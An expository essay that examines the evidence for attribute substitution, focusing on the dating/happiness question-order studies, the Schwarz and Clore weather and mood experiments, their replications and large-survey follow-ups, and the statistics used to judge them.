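# Empirical evidence for attribute substitution: the happiness, mood and Linda studies

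## What attribute substitution claims and how it can be tested

Attribute substitution is the hypothesis that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing the switch. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed it in *Representativeness Revisited* as a shared explanation for heuristics, the mental shortcuts that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied since the early 1970s.

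Writers who present the hypothesis usually point to three experiments. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked American students about their dating and their happiness, and varied which question came first. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, interviewed people on sunny or rainy days about their satisfaction with life. In the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read a short description of a woman and judge the probability of various statements about her.

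The dating and weather studies are much older than the hypothesis and were designed with other theories in mind. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that they wanted to know whether people treat a mood as evidence or whether moods work by changing what people remember. Kahneman and Frederick later cited the dating study as a case of substitution. Whether each effect replicates is therefore a separate question from whether substitution produces it.

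### How one attribute replaces another

Kahneman and Frederick define judgment by heuristic as assessing a target attribute "by substituting a related heuristic attribute that comes more readily to mind". The person is asked about the target attribute but answers with the value of the heuristic attribute. Kahneman's Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), illustrates this with the question of what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year.

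Hardly anyone knows the figure, and working it out would take data that nobody has to hand. Instead, the person thinks of a friend or two whose relationship ended quickly, and gets an impression from how easily such cases come to mind. The person then maps that impression onto the scale the question calls for. If examples come at once, 60 per cent may feel about right. The answer looks like any other estimate because it uses the target attribute's scale, even though the value came from the ease of recall.

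Kahneman attributes the quick impression to System 1, a label for fast, automatic, effortless thinking, and the job of checking it to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. On this account, people answer wrongly when System 1 suggests a wrong answer and System 2 fails to correct it, and the second failure is common because the checking is lax. Frederick's best-known puzzle illustrates this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got it wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan, though all of them could presumably do the sum.

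The model depends heavily on accessibility, the ease with which something comes to mind at the moment of judgment. People register some properties without trying, including size, similarity, mood and whether a thing is pleasant, while other properties take effort to judge. Kahneman concedes that no general theory explains which properties are accessible, and this invites the complaint that a researcher can call an attribute accessible whenever that fits the data. He answers that accessibility can be checked independently, because judgments of a less accessible property should take longer and should be disrupted more when the person has to hold a string of digits in memory.

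The definition excludes anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it, because anchoring makes a particular value of the target attribute accessible and does not replace that attribute with another. It also excludes the deliberate use of a proxy. Kahneman calls substitution a "silent process", and thinks that people who notice the discrepancy between the two attributes adjust their answer or drop it. Lack of awareness is the hardest condition to verify, because all the tests below infer it from the answers people give.

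### Making an attribute more accessible

If people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, then using a preliminary task to bring a candidate attribute to mind should increase its influence. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote down three very pleasant or three very unpleasant events from their present lives. Later, under a different pretext, they rated their happiness and satisfaction with life as a whole. Those who had listed pleasant events gave higher ratings.

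Instead of giving participants a task, researchers can ask a specific question before the general one. They then measure the correlation between the two answers, r, which ranges from −1 to +1. At +1, the answers rise together in a perfect straight line. At −1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0, a straight line does not help predict one from the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of .5 corresponds to a quarter. If r is much higher when the specific question comes first than when it comes second, there is a question-order effect, and the specific topic has apparently gained weight in the general judgment.

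If people rate their lives more highly after thinking of three pleasant events, accessible information has affected their answer, but this doesn't establish substitution. The events are part of their lives, so they may be judging the right attribute from an unrepresentative sample of evidence, which is roughly how Strack and colleagues describe the process. Substitution would require them to judge one topic in place of their life as a whole.

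Attribute substitution can also be tested by making the target attribute more accessible, which should reduce errors. Lee (2019), in *An indirect debiasing method*, did this through prior tasks. Across three experiments, people made fewer errors in judging likelihoods, including base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common a category is when deciding whether somebody belongs to it. The benefit disappeared when participants had to do a second mental task at the same time. This fits a model in which correction needs both a reminder and spare mental capacity, although a reminder could help people who had misread the task just as well as people who had substituted.

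### Discrediting a feeling

When the candidate attribute is a feeling, researchers can give people reason to doubt it as evidence. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, gives the example of Tom, who feels good in Susan's company, possibly because of the weather. People notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings, so Tom is likely to take his good mood as a response to Susan, an error called misattribution. If someone points out the sunshine, he should stop treating the mood as information about her and base his opinion on whatever else he knows.

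Around 1980, Gordon Bower and Alice Isen's group put forward a rival theory, in which a good mood makes pleasant memories easier to retrieve. On this account, Tom likes Susan because he is remembering her best moments. Those memories remain available whatever he believes about the cause of his mood, so the remark about the sunshine should change little. An earlier chapter by Schwarz, *Feelings as information*, makes changing people's beliefs about the cause of their mood a condition of any proper test, because without this a finding that happy people give happier answers could fit either theory.

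When the influence does vanish, that is good evidence that people had been using the feeling as information. It doesn't show that the feeling had replaced the target, since Tom may have weighed his mood alongside other things. The remark may also lead people who have little else to go on to try to subtract the mood's effect and overcorrect, which Schwarz notes would produce a bias in the opposite direction. And a question about the weather may reveal the purpose of the study to participants.

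### Comparing the ratings of separate groups

In the strictest test, one group rates a set of items on the target attribute, another group rates the same items on the suspected heuristic attribute, and the researcher compares the two groups' ratings. This test does not require manipulating accessibility. It uses separate groups because a person who makes both ratings may let one influence the other, or may guess from the pairing what the experimenter is testing.

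Kahneman and Tversky ran such a test in 1973 with a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. The sketch described him as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, which measures representativeness. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, read that the sketch dated from Tom's high-school years and was based on personality tests of doubtful validity. They then ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them.

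The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so the resemblance rankings correlated at −.65 with the estimated sizes. Anyone who discounted the dubious sketch and went by size should therefore have produced likelihood rankings that correlated negatively with resemblance. Substitution implies that the likelihood and resemblance rankings should match, and they correlated at .97.

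The result gets much of its force from the fact that the two hypotheses predict opposite signs, which is rare. But the figure is a correlation between group averages over nine fields. Averaging cancels individual quirks, so any one participant's rankings of likelihood and resemblance might not have matched so closely. The groups would also be expected to agree if participants took "likely" to mean something close to "fitting". Kahneman allows that this may happen with some questions. For example, people who judge a basketball team's chances by its relative strength may simply have understood the question that way. For Tom W., he finds it implausible that educated respondents have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity. His argument is reasonable, but the rankings alone do not settle the question.

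People may also understand the question but use the scale to express something else. *Moral contamination*, a set of studies on how an actor's past affects judgments of their deeds, calls this response substitution. For example, people asked about the quality of a company's candy rate it lower because they believe the company markets cigarettes to children. One of the studies, with 162 participants, tested for this by letting some of them state their other thoughts about the actor. If people had been using the rating to express those thoughts, being able to state them separately should have removed the effect.

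### What a question implies

A more general rival explanation comes from the study of conversation. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice set out four maxims that speakers normally follow and listeners expect them to follow: be clear, be relevant, be truthful, and say as much as the listener needs but no more. *Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) argues that people bring these expectations into experiments and surveys, where they probably rely on them more than usual, because a participant who asks what a question means may only be told "Whatever it means to you".

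People can appear to make an error of judgment just because they assume that the information they are given is relevant. In another study by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read that a pool of 100 people contained either 30 or 70 engineers, the rest being lawyers. Given a sketch of a man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, they thought he was an engineer regardless of the mix. Schwarz points to the instructions, where participants read that psychologists had compiled the sketches from interviews and tests, that experts had judged them very accurately, and that answers close to the experts' would earn a bonus. A cooperative listener would conclude that the sketch was the relevant information.

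Survey respondents may leave out of a general answer what they have just reported in a specific one, because they expect the questioner to want new information. Strack and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" The second question is probably about the children, but "family" would have included the wife if the first question had been about work. This expectation can hide the influence of accessible information, so the absence of a question-order effect does not by itself refute an account based on accessibility.

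Researchers can test the norm by changing who seems to be asking. Strack, Schwarz and Michaela Wänke had German students rate both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The answers correlated at .75 when the two questions appeared together in one questionnaire, and at .96 when the satisfaction question came in an apparently unrelated questionnaire from another researcher. Students who thought one person was asking both questions seem to have inferred that the questions differed in meaning.

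Conversational inference is a competing explanation for the results of both the dating study and the Linda problem. It holds that people answer the question as they reasonably understood it. In Kahneman's account, the question changes later, after people have understood it correctly, and they don't notice that they are answering a different one. Both processes can lead to the same mark on a rating scale.

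### Small samples and repeated experiments

Kahneman and Tversky's research on heuristics began with a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. Kahneman and Frederick recount that these experts put too much confidence in results from small samples. Readers could make the same mistake with the experiments discussed here.

Any sample differs from the population by chance, and this difference, called sampling error, is larger in small samples. If two answers are unrelated in the population, their correlation (r) will still range from about −.25 to +.25 in 95% of samples of 60 people. With 600 people, the range shrinks to about ±.08.

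The usual measure of the difference between two groups is d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

Sampling error does more harm when journals prefer positive results, which is known as publication bias. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If the true effect is d = 0.2 and a study compares two groups of 20 people, the observed d has to exceed roughly 0.64 to be significant. Every significant finding in the predicted direction is then more than three times the true effect, and the studies that found effects near 0.2 go unpublished. Selective citation can compound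 the problem. A reviewer on the blog Replication Index alleges that Schwarz and Strack, in an influential 1999 chapter on reports of well-being, cite the evidence for their view and hide the evidence against it.

Preregistration partly remedies selective reporting. Researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that gave the desired result. Preregistration also leaves a public record of studies that are never published.

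A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, ideally with many more people, and is the best way to learn whether an effect recurs. It can reveal little about the cause, because it repeats any ambiguities in the original questions. If respondents misread the wording in 1988, they may misread it again in a sample ten times the size. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different procedure or measure, and can separate rival explanations if the new procedure rules one of them out. If it fails, however, the new procedure may be the reason. A failed replication of one study also does not refute the mechanism everywhere. If the order of questions about dating and happiness made no difference, the Tom W. rankings would still need an explanation.

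## Dating and happiness: does question order change the answer?

Strack, Martin and Schwarz designed the dating study to explain why surveys of married people had produced conflicting results. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had asked married people how happy they were with their marriage and with life in general. When the general question came first, 52.4% called themselves "very happy" with life. When it came second, only 38.1% did, even though more than 60% called their marriage very happy. Charles Turner, by contrast, found that people rated their lives more highly after a question about marriage than after one about their finances.

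These results may not conflict. Turner compared two groups who had each answered a specific question first, so the gap could have arisen because thinking about money lowered some people's ratings. Strack and colleagues nevertheless treated the disagreement as real, and proposed that the direction of the effect depends on whether respondents think the two questions belong together. On this account, people who see no link draw on the topic that the specific question brought to mind, while people who see the questions as a pair follow the conversational norm against repeating oneself.

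### The experiments at Illinois

To test this, the researchers asked students about dating instead of marriage. Robert Emmons and Ed Diener had found that students' general happiness was more closely related to their happiness with dating than to their happiness with other areas of life.

In the first experiment, 180 first- and second-year students at the University of Illinois filled in a 15-item questionnaire on student issues. Two of the items were "How happy are you with life in general?" and "How happy are you with your dating?", each with an 11-point scale from "not so happy" to "extremely happy". One group answered the general question first. Another answered the dating question at the bottom of one page and the general question at the top of the next. The remaining students also answered the dating question first, but before that they read an introduction that presented both questions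 as being about "areas of life that may be important for people's overall well-being".

Students who had just rated their dating might have ticked the same number again for life in general. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they asked another 180 students to write down how many times a month they normally went out on a date, so that there was no earlier rating to copy. The table gives the correlations between the dating answer and general happiness.

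| Version of the questionnaire | Happiness with dating | Frequency of dating |
|---|---|---|
| Life in general first | .16 | −.12 |
| Dating first | .55 | .66 |
| Dating first, with joint introduction | .26 | .15 |

In a third experiment, with 40 students at Mannheim, introducing the two questions together cut the correlation between happiness with life and satisfaction with life from .91 to .59. In 1988, the team published its work on the 360 Illinois students as *Priming and communication*.

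Average happiness did not shift significantly in any of the experiments. Question order changed how well a student's dating answer predicted their happiness, but a survey organisation that only wanted the average would have got about the same figure either way. This is awkward for the original purpose of the study, because Schuman and Presser had found a drop of 14 percentage points in the share of very happy people. The Illinois experiments produced no comparable drop, so they offer an explanation for a change in correlations but not for Schuman and Presser's result.

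### How firm the difference is

The correlation of .55 looks much higher than .16, but with 60 students in each group both figures are rough. To compare them, researchers use a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z′ = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The sampling errors of r become lopsided near the ends of its range, but those of the transformed values are roughly normally distributed, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for a group of n people.

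Here .16 becomes 0.161 and .55 becomes 0.618, a difference of 0.457. The standard error of the difference is √(1/57 + 1/57), or 0.187. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives 2.44, the figure Strack and colleagues report. If order made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 0.7% of the time, and in either direction about 1.5% of the time.

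The result is statistically significant, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval on the difference runs from 0.09 to 0.82. If the true correlation were .16 with the general question first, the correlation with dating first could be anywhere from about .25, a small increase, to about .76, a very large one.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence. The difference between −.12 and .66 is 0.913 on the transformed scale, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.28. The working paper reports a test value of 5.04, whereas the printed correlations give 4.88, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Sampling error alone is a poor explanation for a gap this large. Publication bias could still have exaggerated it, because with groups of 60 a transformed difference must exceed about 0.37 to be significant.

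The low correlations in the groups that answered the general question first are also a little suspicious. The researchers chose dating because it was supposed to matter so much to students' happiness, and .16 is weak for the area of life that matters most. If that group's correlation fell below the true figure by chance, the effect of question order would look larger than it is. The −.12 is less surprising, since some people are content to date rarely.

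### More weight, or a different question?

When Kahneman retold the study as a case of substitution, he used only the second experiment. He gives the correlations as .12 and .66, although the .12 was −.12 in the original. This error hardly matters, because in a group of 60 neither −.12 nor .12 differs reliably from zero. More importantly, he leaves out the smaller effect in the first experiment and the joint introduction in both. In his account, the dating question prompts an emotional evaluation of one's love life, which is still in mind when the student reaches the happiness question, and the student reports it instead.

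The effect of the joint introduction is hard to explain by accessibility alone. Students who read it had also just reported how often they dated, and the introduction mentioned dating again, so the topic should have been at least as accessible as it was without the introduction. If people simply answer with whatever comes to mind most easily, the correlation should have stayed near .66, but it fell to .15. Apparently the students understood "life in general" as the larger topic and could set dating aside when they had a reason to. The evidence for this comes mainly from the second experiment, because the drop from .55 to .26 in the first is significant only in a one-tailed test.

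Kahneman could reply that a heading listing dating and life side by side might well make students notice the substitution and correct it. This fits his model, but the same drop in correlation could then come from students catching a mistake or from their working out what the questioner wanted to know, and the experiment cannot show which.

A further difficulty is that dating, like the pleasant events in the earlier experiment, is part of life, so the students may only have given one component too much weight. Suppose that each student's general rating is a weighted average of dating and everything else, that the two are unrelated, and that both vary equally from student to student. If w is the weight on dating, the correlation between dating and the general rating is

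r = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

A correlation of .16 then corresponds to a weight of about 14%, and .55 to about 40%. On this reading, the students who answered the dating question first gave dating nearly three times its usual weight, but still based most of their answer on other things.

Suppose instead that some students replace the general question and answer only about their dating, while the rest ignore dating. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the correlation equals the share of students who substitute, so a rise from .16 to .55 would mean that this share rose from 16% to 55%. Both explanations predict the same correlations, but only the second involves substitution as Kahneman and Frederick define it.

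The individual answers might help to decide between the two explanations. If half the students had substituted completely, many pairs of answers in the first experiment should match almost exactly, with a looser scatter among the rest. If everybody had given dating a little more weight, the scatter should narrow across the whole group. Strack and colleagues report correlations, averages and standard deviations, which don't settle the question.

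It is also unclear how much weight students should give dating. Nobody can show that it ought to count for 14% of a happy life in the way that one can show the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. If question order changes the weight, the answers are inconsistent, and at most one order produces the judgment that the student would endorse on reflection. But the students who answered the general question first, with nothing to remind them of dating, might be the ones who neglected something important.

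### Larger samples

Schwarz and Strack repeated the basic comparison in 1991 with Hans-Peter Mai, asking 100 people about satisfaction with their relationship and with their "life-as-a-whole". The correlation was .67 when the relationship question came first and .32 when it came second. The difference on Fisher's scale (q) was 0.48, almost the same as the 0.46 in the first dating experiment. The confidence interval was again wide, from 0.07 to 0.88.

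Results of this kind supported a sweeping view of happiness surveys. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), Schwarz and Strack argued that people form such reports "on the spot" from the information accessible at the time, and that the reports do not reflect a stable inner state. Some information is chronically accessible because a person thinks about it often, and some is accessible only temporarily, as when an earlier question has brought it up. The dating and relationship experiments suggested that temporarily accessible information could have a very strong influence.

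Other researchers mostly found weaker effects. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the available studies in a 2005 meta-analysis and, in the same paper, reported that they had tried and failed to reproduce the order effect. According to Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, the meta-analysis showed that earlier questions had only a small effect on life satisfaction judgments, and that the pattern was inconsistent across studies.

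The largest test was part of *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 published findings in laboratories around the world. Klein and colleagues chose the 1991 relationship study, not the dating study, and asked 7,460 people its two questions. The correlation was .38 when the relationship question came first and .44 when it came second, a q of −0.07 with an interval from −0.12 to −0.02. The difference is statistically significant and in the opposite direction to the original, but so small that it could be detected only in a very large sample.

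Most of these participants had already done other tasks in the same session, which might have obscured an effect that depends on what people have just been thinking about. In the original study, participants answered the two questions before anything else. Klein and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 470 people who received this task first. Among them, the correlation was .41 in both question orders, so q was 0.00, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.18.

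This subsample is the fairest comparison with the 1991 study. It rules out an effect anywhere near 0.48 but is less decisive about small effects. A q of 0.18 would raise the correlation from .41 to about .55, which would still matter to someone studying how much relationships contribute to happiness.

Schimmack later reanalysed the 2005 data for publication bias in Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*. He plotted each study's effect against its sampling error. If every study were published, small and large studies should show about the same average effect, with more scatter among the small ones. Effects will instead grow with sampling error if small studies were published mainly when they found an effect. Schimmack found a clear upward slope (z = 3.85). Extending the line to a study with no sampling error gives an estimated effect close to zero (z = 1.70,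 p = .088). The three results from Strack and Schwarz lie well above the line, so they are unusually large even for small studies.

Such a slope could also arise if researchers arrange the questions more carefully in small experiments than in large surveys, and that care makes the effect larger. And a p-value of .088 does not establish that the true effect is zero. Schimmack is a long-standing critic of this research, and he is reanalysing his own meta-analysis. His conclusion is more convincing because the Many Labs result was also close to zero. That result came from a different team and could not have suffered from selective publication in the same way.

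Even so, question order can matter for topics other than relationships. In a web experiment with 648 people, the correlation between self-rated health and life satisfaction was .31 when life satisfaction came first and .64 when health came first. It was .51 when other questions separated the two. The difference between the orders is nearly as large as in the 1991 study, and the groups were several times bigger.

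### Stability from one moment to the next

If people judge their lives by whatever comes to mind, their answers should vary noticeably from one occasion to the next. Replication Index cites the 2005 meta-analysis as evidence against this. Life satisfaction scales that combine several questions have retest correlations above .8 over a month, so people who score high the first time usually score high the second time. But these scales are more reliable than the single question used in the dating study. People who fill in the same questionnaire twice also see the same preceding questions both times, which could explain part of the agreement.

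Lucas, Freedman and Cornman (2018), in *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, avoided that problem by using data in which people judged their lives more than once during a single interview, with questions in between that gave them plenty of new material to think about. If accessible information affects judgments as strongly as the dating study suggests, the later judgment should have shifted towards whatever the interview had covered. Lucas and colleagues found that the intervening questions had only small effects, and that the judgment's place in the interview made little difference. Respondents may have remembered their first answer and repeated it for consistency, which could hide some influence but would not explain why placement made so little difference.

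### Does the effect depend on context?

Defenders of the original result can point out that Strack and colleagues never predicted a uniform effect. In their theory, asking the specific question first raises the correlation when respondents see the questions as unrelated and lowers it when they see them as a pair. According to the working paper, placing questions back to back or giving them the same response format may encourage people to treat them as a pair. The paper also quotes an earlier review by Schuman and Graham Kalton, who thought that order effects occur "only under very special circumstances". On this view, the correlation in Many Labs was slightly lower when the relationship question came first because participants took the two similarly worded satisfaction questions as a pair and left their relationship out of the general answer.

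The 1991 participants answered the same two questions, yet the correlation between their answers rose to .67. The defence does not explain why one group would see the questions as a pair and the other would not. The other tasks in the session do not seem to explain the difference, since the effect was also absent among the 470 people who had no tasks before the two questions. The health experiment raises a similar problem, because its questions were also next to each other and the correlation rose sharply. Unless researchers measure how respondents understood the questions, the theory can be made to fit a rise, a fall or no change after the fact.

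The joint introduction is a better test because it controls that understanding directly, and the theory predicts in advance that the correlation will fall. Klein and colleagues compared only the two orders, so their data don't test this prediction. Non-exhaustive web searches up to December 2026 found no preregistered direct replication of the dating study. The *Registered Replication Report* (2016) concerns another 1988 paper by Strack and Martin, with Sabine Stepper, about whether people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth.

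## Weather, mood and satisfaction with life

Norbert Schwarz had noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. In 1980–81, he and Gerald Clore ran two experiments at the University of Illinois to test whether people treat their moods as evidence about their lives. They tried to influence how students felt, whereas Strack and colleagues later tried to influence what students were thinking about when they judged their lives.

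### The soundproof room

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates came to a small, dark, soundproofed room in Clore's basement laboratory for what they thought was a study of "memory for sound". The researchers told some of them that earlier participants had felt "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room, told others that earlier participants had felt "elated" and "kind of high", and told the rest nothing about the room's effects.

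The students then listened to sequences of three piano notes, which they would have to recognise later. To fill the 25-minute wait, they described a happy or sad event from their lives in great detail, supposedly to help the researchers develop a questionnaire. They then rated their lives. Combining the two kinds of event with the three messages about the room gave six groups of about ten students each.

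Students who had described a happy event reported more satisfaction with life than those who had described a sad one. But according to *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, the sad mood had no such effect on students who could attribute it to the room. Students who felt sad in a room that supposedly made people elated had more reason to take their sadness seriously, and it lowered their ratings more.

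The design favoured the rival theory, that a bad mood lowers satisfaction by bringing bad memories to mind. Everyone in the sad groups had just spent a long time writing about a bad memory, so that memory should have been very easy to recall whatever they believed about the room. Schwarz and Clore found that the memory had little effect on the reported satisfaction of students who had discounted the feeling that came with it.

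### The telephone interviews

The researchers thought the first experiment was somewhat artificial, so they used the weather to vary mood in the second. They took telephone numbers from the student directory and assigned them in advance to sunny or rainy conditions. They called the sunny group on the first two sunny days of spring, when students were playing Frisbee outdoors for the first time in months. They called the rainy group several days into a new spell of low cloud and rain.

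The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town, which made it natural to ask some people, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The interviewer told others that the study was about how weather affects mood, and didn't mention the weather to a third group. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with life. The 84 participants again formed six groups of about 14.

When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, people were much more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) puts the gap at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The gap disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather, even in passing.

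The disappearance of the gap is more informative than the gap itself. Sunshine might raise satisfaction because people spend the day outside with their friends, so their lives really are going a little better. Asking about the weather would not change that, but it would give people a reason to discount their mood as evidence of how well their lives are going, as the remark about the sunshine did for Tom.

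This comparison is also better controlled than the one between sun and rain. The interviews took place on only two sunny days and two rainy days, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much coursework was due. An approaching deadline would matter whether or not someone asked about the weather. The interviewers' expectations could also have influenced the results, since they knew what the weather was and thought that people were "obviously" happier in the sun. But Schwarz and Clore found that none of the interviewers had noticed the effect of mentioning the weather, so it is hard to attribute that effect to them.

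In both experiments, an external explanation affected only people in bad moods. Schwarz and Clore had expected this because they thought people look harder for the causes of unpleasant feelings than of pleasant ones. They later called their initial interpretation of the asymmetry "off the mark". The telephone result may have a simpler explanation. Simonsohn points out that people were unusually dissatisfied on the rainy days but not unusually satisfied on the sunny ones, so the sunny groups may have had no unusually good mood to discount. This would not explain the first experiment, in which students had just relived a happy event.

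The asymmetry also means that the telephone result depends largely on one group, the 14 or so people who were called on a rainy day and not told anything about the weather. Simonsohn calculates a standard deviation of about 1.69, so the 1.7-point gap is a d of about 1.0. With 14 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.8, so the original data are compatible with anything from a small effect to a very large one.

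### Weather in large surveys

Researchers can estimate the effect of weather far more precisely by matching survey interviews to weather records. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, did this with an Australian survey based on repeated interviews with the same people. They report "robust evidence" that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction. Simonsohn describes the effect in the same 90,000 observations as basically zero.

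These descriptions are less contradictory than they sound. If 90,000 independent answers, with the standard deviation of 1.52 found in Australia, were split evenly between good and bad weather, a difference of 0.02 points would be statistically significant, though it would be less than an eightieth of the original 1.7-point gap. The effect Feddersen and colleagues found is far smaller than that gap, but in an earlier version of their paper, *Subjective Well-Being* (2012), they compared it to the effect of acquiring a mild disability, so they did not regard it as trivial.

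Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no evidence that the weather systematically influenced life satisfaction in a sample of almost a million Americans. In *Does Daily Sunshine make you Happy?*, Buscha used data from the British Household Panel Survey and found a link between sunshine and job satisfaction, but concluded that the weather's effect on well-being was generally very small.

Other studies did find an effect. Barrington-Leigh (2008), in *Weather as a transient influence on survey-reported satisfaction with life*, used two Canadian telephone surveys of 5,600 and nearly 20,000 people. Only some lived near suitable weather stations, and the analysis with the fullest controls covered 4,955 people. It compared people interviewed in the same area and calendar month, so that sunny places and seasons could not produce the result. People were less satisfied after a cloudy week, but the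 temperature, rain and snow on the day of the interview made no clear difference.

In that analysis, the odds of giving a higher rating were about half as large after a completely overcast week as after a completely sunny one. (Barrington-Leigh gives a ratio of 0.42, but the printed coefficient implies 0.53.) The 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the effect could be large or very small. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The Impact of Daily Weather Conditions on Life Satisfaction*, again found an effect in two large Canadian health surveys, and it was stronger among women and people in poor health.

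*Some Like It Mild and Not Too Wet* (Connolly Pray, 2011) analysed a survey of 3,982 people in the United States from the summer of 2006. Women reported lower life satisfaction when it rained on the day of the interview, but men did not. Rain on the previous day had no detectable effect, as one would expect if the influence of rain is brief. However, Connolly Pray tested men and women separately on four kinds of satisfaction and several measures of weather, which made it more likely that some results would be significant by chance.

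The studies that found an effect also differ on which weather matters. Rain on the day lowered satisfaction among American women, whereas cloud over the preceding week lowered it in the first Canadian study. Because the effects are small and take a different form in each dataset, they only weakly support the telephone experiment, even if some of them are real.

### Does the weather work through mood?

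Two survey results fit attribute substitution. If people fall back on their mood when a question is hard, the weather should affect their answers to hard questions more than to easy ones. Feddersen and colleagues compared satisfaction questions of differing complexity and concluded that weather effects arise because life satisfaction is hard to report. In Connolly Pray's data, rain lowered women's satisfaction with life overall but had no clear effect on their satisfaction with home, health or work, which are narrower topics.

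Other results from the same kind of data fit badly with the idea that cloud lowers satisfaction with life by lowering mood. One of Barrington-Leigh's surveys asked people how happy they were at present, which should be closer to their mood than satisfaction with life is. If the idea were right, cloud should affect happiness at least as much as satisfaction, but Barrington-Leigh found no reliable effect on happiness. The happiness question offered only four answers, but cloud still had a clear effect on satisfaction when Barrington-Leigh reduced its ten-point scale to four points.

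Barrington-Leigh suggests that people may see more of their friends in a sunny week and remember this when they judge their lives. The weather would then affect satisfaction through what people had done. However, the estimate for happiness is too uncertain to rule out an effect of similar size, so the comparison is evidence against the mood explanation but does not refute it.

The survey also asked people how they had felt during three randomly chosen periods of the previous day. Connolly Pray found that women reported less tiredness, stress and sadness if it had rained heavily that day. She wonders whether respondents blamed some of their tiredness on the rain and left it out of their answers. If so, they corrected for rain when reporting their feelings but not when judging their lives. If the rain really did make them less stressed and sad, it can hardly have lowered their satisfaction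 with life by worsening their mood.

### Simonsohn's comparison

Simonsohn considers three differences between the surveys and the telephone experiment that might explain why the surveys did not show a large effect. Schwarz and Clore chose days that were likely to have a strong effect on mood, whereas the surveys covered the whole year. Survey respondents also answered many questions before the one about life satisfaction, and might have attributed their mood to the topic of an earlier question. Finally, a national sample is more varied than a group of students, which could make an effect harder to detect.

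Simonsohn argues against the first explanation on the grounds that the original gap came from the rainy days, which resembled the days just before them, as most days in a survey do. This is not quite decisive, because rain may be especially depressing when winter has just returned after two days of spring. He has better evidence from Lucas and Lawless, who found that the weather did not matter more when it was unusual for the season or different from that of recent days.

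Simonsohn replies to the second explanation that the students had also been making judgments all day before the telephone call, about their classes, their friends and probably the weather. If earlier judgments use up a mood's influence, they should have done so in the 1983 study too. The explanation would work only if a mood regained its influence between those judgments and the call, but not during a survey interview.

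The third explanation does not fit the data, because ratings varied slightly less in Australia than in Illinois, with standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.69. The Australian survey also covered the same people more than once, so its analysts could remove stable differences between them, which accounted for half of the variation.

Simonsohn also thinks the original effect is too large to believe. On the same scale, people who married in the past year and people who were widowed differ by about 1.5 points, which is less than the 1.7-point gap between sunny and rainy days in the original study. The effect might be much smaller on ordinary days than on the days Schwarz and Clore selected, but it should still be easy to find in a sample of 90,000.

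In a 2013 email, Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, not about weather or life satisfaction. The surveys did not measure mood, so in his view they did not replicate the study. Simonsohn replied that researchers can test whether rain affects reported satisfaction without measuring mood, and that the original result is surprising partly because it is hard to change mood through the weather. He accepted that the mood-as-information theory could still be true.

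Schwarz's objection defends the theory but raises doubts about the telephone experiment. If the weather usually affects mood too little for surveys to test the theory, it is harder to see how the weather produced a 1.7-point gap through mood in 1983. The objection also doesn't apply to experiments that change people's moods directly.

### Changing moods directly

Laboratory experiments had appeared to show very large effects of mood. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes later studies in which Schwarz and colleagues varied mood through the result of a football match or the pleasantness of a room. A review by Yap and colleagues found that experiments on mood and life satisfaction averaged only 11 people per group. With groups that small, an effect is statistically significant only if d exceeds about 0.9. The published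 effects typically ranged from 1 to 2.5.

Lucas argues that effects of this size are implausible because the procedure has to change people's moods, and the change in mood then has to alter their judgments. If the procedure raises mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood raises satisfaction by 0.4, satisfaction should rise by only 0.4 standard deviations. Yet the published effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the typical effects of such procedures on mood.

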